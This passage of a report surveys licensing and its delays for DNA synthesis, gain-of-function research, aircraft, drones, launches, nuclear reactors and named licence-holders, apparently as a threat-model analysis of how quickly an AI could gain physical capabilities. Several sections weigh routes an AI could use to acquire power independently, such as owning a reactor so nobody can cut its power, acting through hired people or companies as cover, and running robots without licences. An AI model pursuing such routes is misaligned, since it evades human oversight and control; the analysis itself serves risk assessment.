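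The White House tightened this layer of control on 28 July 2026. Earlier federal frameworks relied on a limited list of pathogens, while the new policy is based on what the research could lead to (Cobb, 2026, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*). It bans federal support for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which broadly means work that could make a pathogen or toxin more harmful and have serious consequences for society. It also restricts collaboration with certain foreign organisations and countries.

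Where the danger is less clear, the lead researcher and a review body at the institution must weigh the risks and benefits and write a plan to reduce the risks before the project goes to further review. A single independent board will serve all federal agencies. The agencies had until late October to set it up and until late November to publish their guidance.

An AI could write the risk assessment in minutes, but it could not make the agencies ready to review it any sooner. NIH paused research of this kind in June 2025. Under the July 2026 policy, projects flagged during that pause remain suspended until the agencies finish their guidance and review arrangements. The researchers had already waited about 13 months when the policy came out.

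This control works through federal money. A funder can withdraw a grant or bar an institution from future ones, which is a serious threat to a university but a weaker one to an organisation that has never applied for a grant. An organisation must register to possess a select agent, regardless of who funds its work.

### Rules on orders for synthetic DNA

Researchers often buy DNA from companies that make it to order. These companies can screen orders by checking the customer's identity and looking for sequences linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. Screening can take place before anyone possesses an organism, so it could stop some misuse earlier than registration does.

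American policy on nucleic acid screening has changed several times. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces it from voluntary guidance in 2010 to a later requirement tied to federal funding, which a presidential order reversed in mid-2025. The same order called for a replacement. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, reports in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that the White House published one on 5 November 2026, 15 months late.

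When the policy takes full effect in October 2027, anyone who receives federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from approved suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers, report orders that raise concern and keep records for at least eight years. The machines must run only jobs that an approved screening service has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

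Under the previous framework, suppliers mostly attested to their own compliance. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide from a research-training provider, explains that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will now set the standards and verify the screening services. The health department will publish a list of approved suppliers. A violation can end an institution's funding immediately and make it ineligible for more for up to five years. NTI notes that one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

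In December 2026 the screening policy is still being phased in and covers only federally funded buyers. Bills in both houses of Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend screening to other buyers, but neither has passed. NTI wants Congress to combine them into one law early in its next term, and major American DNA suppliers have endorsed legislation for the whole market. A law would also be more durable, because a later president can rewrite the policy and NIST's role in it depends on the agency's budget.

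Britain issued voluntary guidance for suppliers and customers of synthetic DNA in October 2024. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025 as part of a wider Biotech Act. Euronews' *EU ministers reach consensus on Biotech Act directive* (2026) reports that ministers agreed in June on a directive connected with the Act. Ministers cannot turn a proposal into law without the European Parliament.

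American rules may affect companies abroad before other governments finish their own rules. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that if suppliers must screen to sell in the United States, foreign companies may adopt screening to keep their American customers. That incentive would be stronger if Congress applied the requirement to every sale.

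## Certificates for aircraft, drones and rocket launches

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves aircraft designs, the factories that build them, the companies that fly them for pay, and commercial rocket launches. Some of these approvals take years, but an actor that only wants to fly does not need the slowest ones.

### What each certificate covers

| Approval | What it covers | What the applicant has to show |
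|---|---|---|
| Type certificate | An aircraft design | Analysis, ground tests and test flights that meet the safety standards |
| Production certificate | A factory | That every aircraft it builds will match the approved design |
| Airworthiness certificate | One aircraft | That it matches the design and is safe to fly |
| Air-carrier certificate | A company that carries people or goods for pay | Suitable managers, manuals, training, maintenance and demonstration flights |
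| Pilot certificate | A person | Passed tests and logged hours, typically 250 to fly aeroplanes for pay |
| Launch licence | One rocket launch or a series | Acceptable risk to the public, and insurance |

An airline buys aircraft that the manufacturer has already certified, so it doesn't need the first two approvals. A company that carries only its own staff and goods generally doesn't need an air-carrier certificate either. People acting for an AI could buy a used business jet, hire a qualified pilot and move their own equipment around the country. The long waits affect anyone who wants to sell flights or build a new kind of aircraft.

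### The operator's certificate

Charter companies, small commuter airlines and drone delivery firms apply for certificates under a set of rules called Part 135. According to the FAA's *14 CFR Part 135 Certification Process*, certification has five phases, with a checkpoint at the end of each.

In the first phase, the company describes the flights it plans, and officials judge whether it is ready to apply. In the second, it files its manuals, its training programme and the names of its managers (see *The people a licence must name*). In the third, inspectors check whether the procedures in the manuals would satisfy the rules. In the fourth, they watch the company train crews, maintain aircraft and fly. The last phase is the paperwork for the certificate.

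The demonstration flights don't take long. A charter company that introduces a jet normally has to fly it for 25 hours without paying passengers. A large airline has to fly 100 hours if the aircraft type has never been in airline service, which takes about two weeks at eight hours a day.

Applicants wait much longer for an inspector. *FAA Certification FAQ*, from the consultancy V1 Rotate, says the queue for new certificates routinely lasts 12 to 18 months because the FAA has too few staff and too many applications. V1 Rotate sells help with applications, so it has a reason to make the process look difficult, and its estimate is weaker evidence than an official count. *FAA Field Offices Facing Monthslong Backlog of Work Orders*, a notice from the law firm Eckert Seamans, reports waits of 60 to 90 days at several offices that handle requests from foreign airlines, and attributes them to staff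 shortages and lapses in federal funding.

Crowell & Moring's *FAA Takes Initial Steps to Reduce Part 135 Certification Backlog* describes draft House legislation that would have required the FAA to cut its average decision time to below 60 days within a year, and to 30 days within two.

Until 2024, a company joined the national queue as soon as its local FAA office received its application, according to *FAA Renews Guidance for Operator Certification Process*, a notice from NAAA, a trade association for crop-spraying pilots. Many of those applicants lacked the necessary paperwork. Since January 2024, the FAA has checked whether applicants are ready before adding them to the queue.

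This change makes fast preparation more valuable. Under the old system, a slow company could hold its place in the queue while it wrote its manuals. Now it has to write them before joining. An AI that did the work in a day could join months before a human team, but it would then wait as long as everybody else.

### Joby's air taxi

Joby Aviation, a Californian company, is developing an electric air taxi that takes off vertically and then tilts its propellers to fly like an aeroplane. It carries a pilot and four passengers. Joby's chairman, Paul Sciarra, says in Roland Berger's *Urban Air Mobility Successfully combining eVTOL vehicles with demand modelling* that talks with the FAA began in 2015. The company applied for a type certificate on 2 November 2018.

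The FAA had no safety standards for such an aircraft, so it and Joby first had to agree which rules applied. In May 2020 they signed a list based on the rules for small aeroplanes. Two years later the FAA decided to treat air taxis as a special class instead, according to Aviation Week's *FAA Releases First eVTOL Certification Basis For Comment* (2022). The FAA published proposed criteria for Joby's aircraft in November 2022 and gave the public about six weeks to comment. It published the final version, *Airworthiness Criteria* (2024), 16 months after the proposal, with responses to 46 commenters, including rival manufacturers and foreign regulators.

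Joby kept working in the meantime, and by February 2024 it had completed the third of the five certification stages, in which it submitted plans for proving that each part of the aircraft was safe (Joby Aviation, *Joby Completes Third Stage of FAA Certification Process*, 2024). In August 2025, Joby reported that it had completed 70% of its share of the fourth stage and that the FAA had completed just over 50% of its own (Joby Aviation, *Joby Reports Second Quarter 2025 Financial Results*, 2025). Some lag is unavoidable because officials can't review a report before they receive it.

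In the fifth stage, Joby has to build aircraft that match the submitted design exactly, and its own pilots have to complete every required test before FAA pilots repeat them (AIN, 2026). In August 2025 the company expected its pilots to start flying the first of these aircraft that year and FAA pilots to follow shortly afterwards. It now expects FAA pilots to begin training on the aircraft in the first half of 2027. The official flight tests would come next and typically take six to 18 months, according to AIN's *Joby and Archer Push eVTOL Passenger Flights to 2027* (2026).

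If the official tests begin in July 2027, the whole effort divides roughly as follows.

| Period | Length in months | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Application to final criteria | 64 | Settling the rules, while Joby designed the aircraft and flew prototypes |
| Final criteria to the start of official tests | About 40 | Building matching aircraft, company tests and FAA review of the evidence |
| Official flight tests | 6 to 18 | FAA pilots repeat the tests |

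Joby would then finish between nine and just over ten years after it applied. The official flights would account for 5–15% of that time, though the company's own test flights also take up part of the earlier periods. Joby hasn't announced a date for its certificate.

An AI could write the safety analyses quickly and might design an aircraft that needed fewer changes. It could also shorten the flight tests by using several aircraft at once, as Joby plans to do. But the FAA would still have to decide which rules a new kind of aircraft must meet, and that took more than five years in this case. A conventional aeroplane would avoid most of this delay because its standards already exist.

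Joby also shows how much flying the law allows before certification. It was flying five aircraft by August 2026, according to Joby Aviation's *Joby Reports Second Quarter 2026 Financial Results* (2026), and has flown demonstrations in Texas and Florida under a federal pilot programme. That programme may let Joby carry paying passengers before it has a type certificate, once FAA pilots have done a substantial part of their testing.

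Its rival Archer has a limited certificate for demonstrating its aircraft to possible customers. *Joby, Archer Push Initial Passenger Operations to 2027* (Ryan, 2026) reports that this certificate covers only runway take-offs and landings. Before Archer can seek permission for vertical ones, a pilot has to take the aircraft from hovering to winged flight, and the company has to log 50 hours of tests. Routine commercial service still requires full certification.

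### A faster certificate in China

The Chinese company EHang has completed the main stages of certification for the EH216-S, an electric aircraft that carries two passengers and no pilot. China's aviation regulator accepted its application in January 2021 and issued the type certificate about 33 months later, in October 2023. The production certificate followed in April 2024. In March 2025, a little over four years after the application was accepted, two companies received certificates to carry paying passengers in the aircraft.

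China also had to write special criteria for a new kind of aircraft, so novelty alone does not explain the difference. The Chinese government has made the "low-altitude economy" a national priority, and the regulator did not change the aircraft's legal category partway through. The EH216-S is also smaller and meant for short trips, and its first operators mainly planned sightseeing flights from fixed sites. EHang's approval shows that a willing regulator can approve an air taxi in about three years, but Joby's aircraft might have taken longer even with such a regulator.

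### Small drones and flights beyond the pilot's sight

Small drones need much less approval. Under the American rules known as Part 107, a person can fly one weighing less than 55 pounds (25 kilograms) for business after passing a written test and a security check and registering the aircraft. The rules don't require a type certificate for the drone or an operator's certificate for the company. The pilot must normally keep the drone in sight and below 400 feet, and may fly only one at a time.

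An operator that wants to send drones further must ask for a waiver or an exemption, or get a Part 135 certificate if it delivers goods for pay. The FAA aims to decide Part 107 waivers within 90 days. Its *Drone Normalization Strategy Report Update 2026* (2026) says that AI has improved how the agency handles them, and that only seven drone operators hold Part 135 certificates.

The FAA wants to replace most of these individual decisions with a general rule, Part 108, which it proposed on 7 August 2025. Operators would get a permit for smaller operations or a certificate for larger and riskier ones. Drones could weigh up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kilograms), and manufacturers would declare that a model met accepted standards instead of seeking a type certificate. Operators would still need approval for the area where they plan to fly, according to Knobbe Martens' *Proposed FAA Rule to Allow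 Drone Operations Beyond Visual Line of Sight* (2025). Some of their staff would have to pass a government security check, as DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) explains.

The FAA's Part 108 rule was still not final on 3 December 2026. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the White House office that reviews regulations had held the final text since 10 July. Congress had ordered the FAA to publish the proposal by September 2024 and the final rule within 16 months of the proposal. The FAA published the proposal 11 months late, which moved the deadline for the final rule to 7 December 2026. A presidential order had set an earlier deadline, which DroneXL (2026) calculates as 1 February 2026, and the FAA missed it.

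DroneXL attributes the delay to a dispute over who must give way. The proposal would in some circumstances require crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position to yield to drones. The FAA reopened public comment on this in January 2026. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found gaps in the FAA's plans for preventing collisions between drones and crewed aircraft.

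These deadlines all apply to writing the rule. Operators won't know how long they will wait for a permit under it until the FAA starts accepting applications. Work on the rule began in 2021, and an AI could have sped it up only by helping or lobbying officials. Once Part 108 takes effect, however, it would suit an AI well, because the proposal is designed for drones that mostly fly themselves and would let staff without pilot certificates oversee several at once.

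### Rocket launches

A company that launches a rocket from the United States needs an FAA licence unless it is flying for the government and under the government's control. Officials assess the payload, the company's insurance, the effects on the environment and the danger to people on the ground. They also consult the defence and foreign-policy departments.

By law, the FAA must decide on an application within 180 days of accepting it. If it hasn't decided after 120 days, it must tell the applicant what is causing the delay. As at the FCC, the time limit doesn't include discussions before filing, which can take months, and officials can pause the count.

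One licence can cover many launches for up to five years, so an established company doesn't wait 180 days before each flight. The FAA oversaw 148 commercial launches and re-entries in the year to September 2024.

New rockets wait longer for approval because their designs keep changing and their failures lead to investigations. SpaceX's first full Starship flight, on 20 April 2023, damaged the launch pad and ended in an explosion. After 138 days of repairs and preparation, SpaceX said on 5 September that the next rocket was ready. The FAA approved the flight 71 days later, on 15 November, after a safety review and a consultation with wildlife officials. The rocket flew on 18 November.

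The FAA has since moved faster. Another Starship broke up in January 2025, and the FAA let SpaceX launch the next one 49 days later, while the investigation was still open. In August 2025 the president ordered officials to simplify the launch rules and speed up environmental reviews.

A new company would usually spend far longer building a rocket than waiting for a launch licence. An AI that only wanted a satellite in orbit could instead pay a launch company to carry it. The FAA would still review the satellite, unless another agency such as the FCC already regulated it.

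### Machines on the ground

Factory and warehouse robots generally need no operating licence in the United States, so a company can buy them, install them and start work without asking a federal agency. Employers must keep their workers safe and inspectors can fine them if they don't, but enforcement mostly happens after the machines are running. The European Union puts more of the burden on manufacturers, which must show that a machine meets safety requirements before they sell it, but the buyer still needs no licence to operate it.

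There are exceptions for particular places and uses. California requires permits for driverless cars on public roads, and some cities license delivery robots on pavements. A new factory may need building and environmental permits, whether people or machines work in it. The FAA's flight rules don't cover drones that stay inside a building.

An AI that wanted to use physical machines could therefore start on the ground. It could control robots on private land and hire ordinary trucking companies to carry goods between sites. Its pace would depend more on how many robots it could buy and how well they worked than on any regulator. The manufacturing robots in Karnofsky's 2021 note on explosive growth would not need a licence to operate, although the space probes they built would need one to launch.

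## Permits for nuclear reactors and materials

Factory robots need no licence to run, but they need electricity, and so do the computers that would run copies of an AI. Data centres run around the clock, so they need firm power, meaning electricity available at any hour and in any weather. Nuclear reactors supply it in large amounts. If each AI chip and its share of the cooling draw two kilowatts, a 300-megawatt reactor can power about 150,000 chips.

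Governments license reactors because an accident can spread radioactive material over a wide area. They also license the material itself, which hospitals, factories and universities use in much smaller quantities, because it can injure people and contaminate land.

A company that only buys electricity from a reactor needs no nuclear licence. It can also use other sources, such as gas turbines or solar panels with batteries (discussed in *Exemptions, emergency powers and operating without a licence*). Reactor licensing mainly hinders an actor that wants to own a reactor, perhaps so that nobody else can cut off its power.

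### From the first meeting to the operating licence

In the United States, a company usually starts talking to the NRC years before it applies. TerraPower, which is building a sodium-cooled reactor at Kemmerer, Wyoming, held more than 60 meetings with the NRC before it applied, according to *Licensing of the Natrium Reactor and Construction Update* by Wilson (2026), a TerraPower executive. The NRC has also approved 15 of the company's topical reports, each covering one technical subject, which can be cited in an application.

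Once the NRC accepts the application, its staff examine whether the plant would be safe in an accident, an earthquake or a flood, and how it would affect the environment. The law also requires a hearing, in which the NRC's commissioners decide whether the staff's review was adequate.

A construction permit lets the company build the plant but not load fuel or run it. The company needs an operating licence to do those things. That requires a second application with the final design, another safety review, and inspections to confirm that the builders followed the design. The company can apply during construction. It can instead seek a combined licence for both stages, but then it has to settle much more of the design before construction starts.

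States may have their own requirements. Wyoming's Industrial Siting Council approved the parts of the Kemmerer project outside the NRC's control in January 2025, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves TerraPower construction permit*.

### How the NRC counted Kemmerer's 18 months

TerraPower applied for a construction permit for Kemmerer Power Station Unit 1 on 28 March 2024 (NRC, *TerraPower, LLC -- Kemmerer Power Station Unit 1 Application*). The NRC accepted the application 47 days later, on 14 May, and first estimated that the safety review would take 27 months (Breakthrough Institute, *The NRC Issues Construction Permit for Terrapower's Natrium Reactor*). It announced on 1 December 2025 that its staff had finished the review (NRC, 2025). The commissioners authorised the permit on 4 March 2026 (NRC, 2026).

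The NRC's *Licensing Efficiencies* lists the review as taking 18 months. Like the agency's other schedules, that figure excludes the 47 days before acceptance and the 93 days between the safety evaluation and the commissioners' decision. The period it covers lasted about 18 and a half months. TerraPower waited 23 months from filing to decision, on top of the years of talks, but the review was still much faster than the NRC had first planned.

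### Executive Order 14300

Executive Order 14300, issued in May 2025, told the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to set fixed deadlines. It allows at most 18 months for a final decision on building and operating a new reactor, and at most 12 months for a decision on continuing to operate an existing one. The NRC has adopted these limits for its schedules but has not yet changed which stages they cover.

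The order also gives the agency a financial reason to finish on time. The NRC charges applicants by the hour, so a long review used to bring in more money. Its 2026 fee rule sets fixed caps on these charges, and NRC staff now have instructions on how to set the caps and what counts as a failure by the applicant.

Two more projects, Clinch River in Tennessee and Long Mott in Texas, received construction permits in the autumn of 2026. Clinch River belongs to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a government-owned power company. Long Mott is a group of four small reactors that the chemical company Dow and the reactor developer X-energy plan to build beside a Dow factory.

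| Project | Filed | Permit | Months from filing to permit | Outlook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kemmerer | March 2024 | March 2026 | 23 | In service in 2031 |
| Clinch River | May 2025 | September 2026 | 16 | No construction date |
| Long Mott | March 2025 | November 2026 | 19 | Dow has not decided whether to build |

If filing counts as the order's "first required step", Clinch River met the 18-month limit and Long Mott narrowly missed it. However, World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026) reports that the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the agency had delivered Long Mott's permit on its 18-month schedule.

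Part of the improvement came from work done before filing. Utility Dive reported in 2025 that the NRC typically took 36 months to issue a construction permit and that X-energy had suggested 30 for Long Mott. X-energy attributed the shorter schedule partly to the quality of its application and to talks with the agency since 2018. TVA already held a permit certifying that the Clinch River site was suitable (World Nuclear News, *First construction permit issued for BWRX-300 SMR in the US*, 2026). An AI could write a better application, but talks before filing would still require NRC staff.

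The last stage has also become faster in one case. The Department of Energy's *Dow, X-energy Receive Construction Permit for Advanced Nuclear Project in Texas* (2026) dates Long Mott's permit to 9 November, ten days after the NRC finished its safety evaluation.

### The Part 53 rules

A new set of licensing rules, Part 53, took effect on 29 April 2026. According to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's guide, *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors*, applicants can choose it instead of the two older sets, Parts 50 and 52. The older rules developed around large water-cooled reactors and prescribe many of those reactors' features. Part 53 limits the radiation people could receive in an accident and leaves the company to show that its design stays within those limits.

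The company does this with a risk assessment that sets out which accidents could happen, how likely each one is and what harm it would do. An AI could probably do much of this calculation quickly, though the law firm expects NRC staff to examine the assessment's quality closely.

Part 53 also makes it easier to put a reactor near a data centre. The NRC has traditionally preferred sites far from large populations, but a company can now propose a site in a town of more than about 25,000 people if it shows that the risk to society is acceptable when weighed against the benefit. It can also ask the NRC to review one design once for several sites, which would help an actor that wanted many identical reactors.

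NRC officials expect design approvals under Part 53 to take 18 months or less and cost about half as much as before. That forecast is untested, because Kemmerer, Clinch River and Long Mott all applied before the rules took effect. Reactors that the Energy or Defense Department authorises follow a different route (see *Exemptions, emergency powers and operating without a licence*).

### Building takes longer than the review

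TerraPower announced the official start of construction at Kemmerer in April 2026, and Bleizeffer (2026), in *Lead contractor pulls out of Gates' Natrium nuclear power plant project*, reports that the company still expects the plant to be in service in 2031. Construction would then take about five years, after a 23-month wait for the permit. If the plant opens in mid-2031, about 87 months after filing, abolishing the review would have saved at most about a quarter of that time. The real saving would probably have been smaller, because TerraPower began work on the non-nuclear parts of the site in June 2024, while the NRC was still reviewing the application.

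The operating licence may not add any delay. TerraPower aims to apply for it by March 2028. If that review also takes 23 months, the decision will come in early 2030, which leaves some time to load fuel and test the reactor before the planned opening.

Bechtel, the lead construction contractor on TerraPower's project, left in September 2026, and TerraPower has to find a replacement. World Nuclear News' *Bechtel steps away from TerraPower project* (2026) reports that TerraPower doesn't expect this to affect the schedule.

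The clearest example of slow construction is Hermes, a test reactor that Kairos Power is building in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The NRC's safety review took 18 months, three fewer than planned. The permit originally required Kairos to finish building by the end of 2026, but the NRC has moved that deadline to 30 April 2029, according to PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Startup Gets Three Extra Years to Finish Test Reactor* (2026). The 28-month extension is longer than the review. Kairos may finish before the new deadline, but it evidently could not count on finishing by the end of 2026.

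Construction at Long Mott and Clinch River is waiting for funding. Dow may consider a preliminary investment decision on Long Mott in 2027, and expects the plant to start up early in the next decade if the project goes ahead. TVA is still negotiating with partners over who will pay for Clinch River. An AI with enough capital could remove that particular delay.

A reactor would still need fuel. Long Mott's reactors will use uranium enriched to a higher level than ordinary reactor fuel, and civilian supplies of this fuel are scarce in the United States. An X-energy subsidiary is building a factory in Tennessee to make it, which needed its own NRC licence. Anyone who owned such a reactor would depend on a handful of licensed fuel suppliers, so their power supply would be less independent than it looked.

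China builds standard reactors faster than the United States does. Zhangzhou 1 took a little over five years from the start of construction in October 2019 to commercial operation in January 2025. Vogtle 3, in Georgia, took more than ten, from March 2013 to July 2023. Chinese companies have built several reactors of similar design in succession, so they have experienced crews and established suppliers. New designs can be slow in China too. Its demonstration pebble-bed plant, the same general type of reactor as Long Mott, took 11 years. With the help of China's nuclear industry, an AI might halve the American building time for a standard reactor, but it would still wait about five years.

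### Restarting closed plants

Restarting a closed reactor can take less time than building a new one. The Associated Press' *US is reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing electricity demand* (2026) describes attempts to revive three American plants, partly to supply data centres. Tom's Hardware's *US restarts three shut-down nuclear reactors to feed AI data centers* puts their combined output at 2.25 gigawatts and names Microsoft and Google as backers. The NRC schedules 18 months for the safety evaluation of a restart, the same as for a new reactor, so a restart saves time in construction.

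The Palisades nuclear plant in Michigan closed in 2022. In July 2025 the NRC approved its return to operation, the first such approval for a plant already being dismantled. The owner, Holtec, began loading fuel at the end of August 2026 but stopped in September after a fuel assembly, a bundle of fuel rods, tilted out of position. By 30 November the reactor was fuelled and reassembled but still shut down, according to World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (2026). *Palisades power plant to restart before end of year* (Combs, 2026) reported that Energy Secretary Chris Wright expected it to restart before the end of the year. Even with an existing plant, the physical work after approval has taken at least 16 months.

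The Crane plant in Pennsylvania, formerly Three Mile Island Unit 1, closed in 2019 and is due to restart in 2027. The NRC finished its environmental review in September 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026). The plant also needed a grid connection, so its owner, Constellation, got another federal agency's permission to transfer 760 megawatts of connection rights from a different power station, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project* (2026).

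Few closed reactors are in good enough condition to restart, and the three being restarted already have owners. An AI could try to buy their electricity or the company that holds the licence (*Buying a licensed company or working through one* covers the licence transfer).

### Whether faster reviews are less safe

The NRC says it has removed waste without weakening its safety checks. Nieh told reporters "We are not rushing our work" and that much of the technical work behind the new rules had been under way for more than a decade, according to POWER Magazine's *How Trump's EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026). Some of the savings support this. When Kairos applied to build a second plant, Hermes 2, the NRC reused environmental information from the first, and the review needed 43% fewer resources than planned.

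Some new reactor designs may also need smaller emergency planning zones. X-energy coats each particle of its fuel to hold in radioactive material even at very high temperatures. It expects to need a zone of only 400 metres, compared with 16 kilometres for a conventional reactor.

The case against the reforms is that they change how the agency judges safety as well as how fast it works. The order directs the NRC to reconsider the assumption that any dose of radiation raises the risk of cancer. It also directs the agency to cut its advisory committee of independent safety experts to the minimum the law allows and limit the committee's licensing work to new or noteworthy issues.

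The public may have fewer chances to object. Long Mott was the first commercial reactor project to go without a full environmental impact statement since American law began requiring them, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Long Mott Environmental Assessment Marks Progress Toward Modernized NRC Environmental Reviews*. Nieh acknowledged that the public gets no draft to comment on and no public meeting when the NRC uses the shorter assessment for licence renewals.

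Another risk of two-stage licensing is that officials in a hurry will leave a difficult question for the operating licence. By the time they return to it, the company may have spent billions of dollars, and the officials will be under pressure to accept what it has built.

Faster reviews also rely more on operators to report their own problems. Combs (2026), in *Damaged nuclear fuel assembly retrieved but criticism of Palisades restart plan escalates*, reports that the NRC warned the Palisades operator about a "chilled work environment", the industry's term for a workplace where staff are afraid to raise safety concerns.

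None of the newly permitted reactors has run yet, so accident records can't settle the argument. Reusing earlier work seems unlikely to do harm, but cutting outside review is riskier because independent experts and the public can catch mistakes the staff miss. They can also ask who is behind an application, which would matter if an AI were using a company as cover.

### Licences for radioactive materials

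The NRC licenses most radioactive materials outside reactors, but most states have taken over this work within their borders. The requirements depend on how dangerous the material is. Anyone can buy a household smoke detector containing a tiny amount of americium without a licence. Certain factory gauges come under a general licence, which covers every qualifying user without an individual application. Larger amounts, such as those used to treat cancer or sterilise medical equipment, require a specific licence. The applicant has to describe the material, the building, the planned use and the staff's training.

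International guidance ranks radioactive sources in five categories, and American rules add security requirements for the top two. Officials generally visit unfamiliar applicants before licensing them for the more dangerous materials. Employees who will have unsupervised access to sources in the top two categories must pass a background check that includes fingerprinting. Government auditors have found weaknesses in the vetting of applicants. The NRC (2026) has nevertheless proposed removing some background-check and reporting rules that it considers outdated.

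A materials licence usually takes far less time to get than a reactor permit, because the applicant may already have a suitable building and the safety questions are simpler. It also gives its holder much less power, since it does not cover running a reactor, and much stricter controls apply to uranium and plutonium that could be used in a nuclear weapon.

Suppliers must confirm that a customer is licensed before they ship the more dangerous radioactive sources, and a national database tracks sources in the top two categories. The licence check can stop an unlicensed buyer before the material leaves the supplier, whereas someone who wants to fly a drone unlawfully can buy one without such a check.

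## The people a licence must name

Most of the licences described so far depend on named people as well as documents. An AI cannot lawfully take the place of these people, though it can fill in their forms. A regulator can question the people named, reject them, ban them from the industry or refer them to a prosecutor.

### Why an AI cannot hold a licence itself

An applicant needs legal personality, which is the capacity to own property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. Human beings ("natural persons" in law) and companies have it, but AI systems in the United States and Britain do not, so an AI would have to act through a company or a human being.

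Licensing laws also require people to hold certain roles in a company. The U.S. Code's *Formation of national banking associations* requires a national bank to have at least five founders, all of them natural persons. Federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, require at least five elected directors. The statute on GovInfo requires every director to be an American citizen, though the OCC can waive this for a minority of the board, so a five-member board needs at least three citizens.

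The rules for ordinary companies are looser. Delaware, the legal home of most large American companies, allows a board with a single director, who must be a natural person. Britain lets one company serve as a director of another, as long as the second company also has at least one human director.

Some American legislators want to make the bar explicit. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against recognising an AI as a legal person, and a bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would do the same and also stop an AI from serving as a company director or officer. In September 2025 Albania's government announced an AI "minister" called Diella for public procurement, but the president's decree made the prime minister, Edi Rama, responsible for it.

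Legal scholars have suggested ways to bring AI closer to legal personality. Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, has argued that a limited liability company could bind itself to follow a program's decisions and then carry on without any human members. Other scholars doubt that courts would accept this, and many US states dissolve a company that has had no members for 90 days. *How to Count AIs* proposes a new kind of company that AIs would run and people would own. Under either proposal, licensing laws would still require human directors, pilots or reactor operators until legislators changed them.

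### What each check tests

| Role | Identity and record | Competence | Independence | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US bank director or executive | Fingerprints; credit, criminal and regulatory records | Experience and interviews | Ties to the bank's management | Usually within the 120-day review |
| British senior bank manager | Criminal record, references and finances | Experience, sometimes an interview | Conflicts of interest | Up to three months |
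| Airline manager | Usually a pilot's or mechanic's certificate | Recent experience, typically three years | No specific test | Little for a qualified person |
| Reactor operator | Background check, drug tests, psychological assessment | Written examination and operating test | No specific test | About 18 months to two years of training |
| Responsible official at a select-agent laboratory | FBI check | Knowledge of the rules | Links to terrorist groups and foreign powers | 45 days or less in 2005 |

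### Bank directors and executives

The background reports and fingerprints in a charter application cover the bank's main shareholders as well as its organisers, directors and executives. The OCC's *Background Investigations* (2025) explains that staff check these people against credit records, FBI files, other regulators' records and news databases. They also search the reports of suspicious transactions that banks send to the Treasury. If someone's account doesn't match these records, the OCC may ask for an explanation, which can delay the application. If an applicant misleads the OCC, it can refuse the application, cancel an approval it has already given, or refer the matter for prosecution.

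A conviction for dishonesty, breach of trust or money laundering bars a person from working at an insured bank unless the FDIC consents. For certain crimes, the FDIC cannot consent until ten years after the conviction.

These checks add little time because they run alongside the rest of the review. If the OCC is ready to decide before all the replies have arrived, and it has no reason to expect bad news, it can let the person start work while the check continues.

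Competence is harder to supply quickly. In *Charters* (2021), the OCC expects the proposed chief executive to help develop the business plan and to have managed a bank or held a senior post at a similar company. Chorazak and colleagues advise that regulators will interview directors and managers, who will have to show that they understand the plan. An AI could write the plan and coach the directors, but they would have to learn it at human speed. It could not give them the years of relevant experience that the proposed teams at Wise and Bunq lacked, so it would have to recruit people who already had that experience.

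The OCC also wants directors who can act independently and challenge managers' proposals. Its manual treats directors as independent if they have no family ties or significant business relationships with the bank or its management. It warns that a board under "excessive management influence" may be unable to do its job.

For the first two years after a bank opens, the OCC can normally veto new directors and officers. After that, a healthy bank generally chooses its own.

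### Britain's senior managers

For as long as a British bank operates, nobody may take up a senior management post there without approval from the FCA or the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. The regulators ask whether the candidate is honest, competent and financially sound. They have had three months to decide, and in 2025 the government announced plans to cut this to two. If a manager leaves unexpectedly, someone else can usually fill in for up to 12 weeks without approval.

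Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks the rules in a manager's area, the regulator can act against them for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. A senior manager whose reckless decision causes a bank to fail can go to prison for up to seven years. A manager who approved whatever an AI recommended would therefore take a personal risk, although the penalty would come after the damage.

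### Airline managers and reactor operators

Under the FAA's Part 119 rules, a charter company with more than one pilot normally needs a director of operations, a chief pilot and a director of maintenance. A large airline also needs a director of safety and a chief inspector. A charter company's director of operations must usually have spent at least three of the past six years managing or commanding commercial flights. If one of the required posts falls vacant, the company must tell the FAA within ten days.

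An AI could not shorten those three years, but it could hire someone who had already completed them. The delay would then be the time needed to find and recruit a suitable manager. The FAA can also accept a manager with different experience if it considers the person equally capable.

Reactor operators are harder to hire from elsewhere, because each operator's licence covers a particular plant. An experienced operator who moves to another plant normally has to train for it and pass its examinations. Only licensed operators, or trainees under their supervision, may work the controls, and a licensed operator must be at the controls whenever the reactor is running.

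A conventional plant with one running reactor must have at least four licensed people on site, two of them senior operators. If it uses five crews to cover nights, weekends and training, it needs at least 20. Newer designs may need fewer. The NRC has accepted a plan by the reactor developer NuScale for three operators to run up to 12 small reactors from one control room.

### The responsible official and the FBI check

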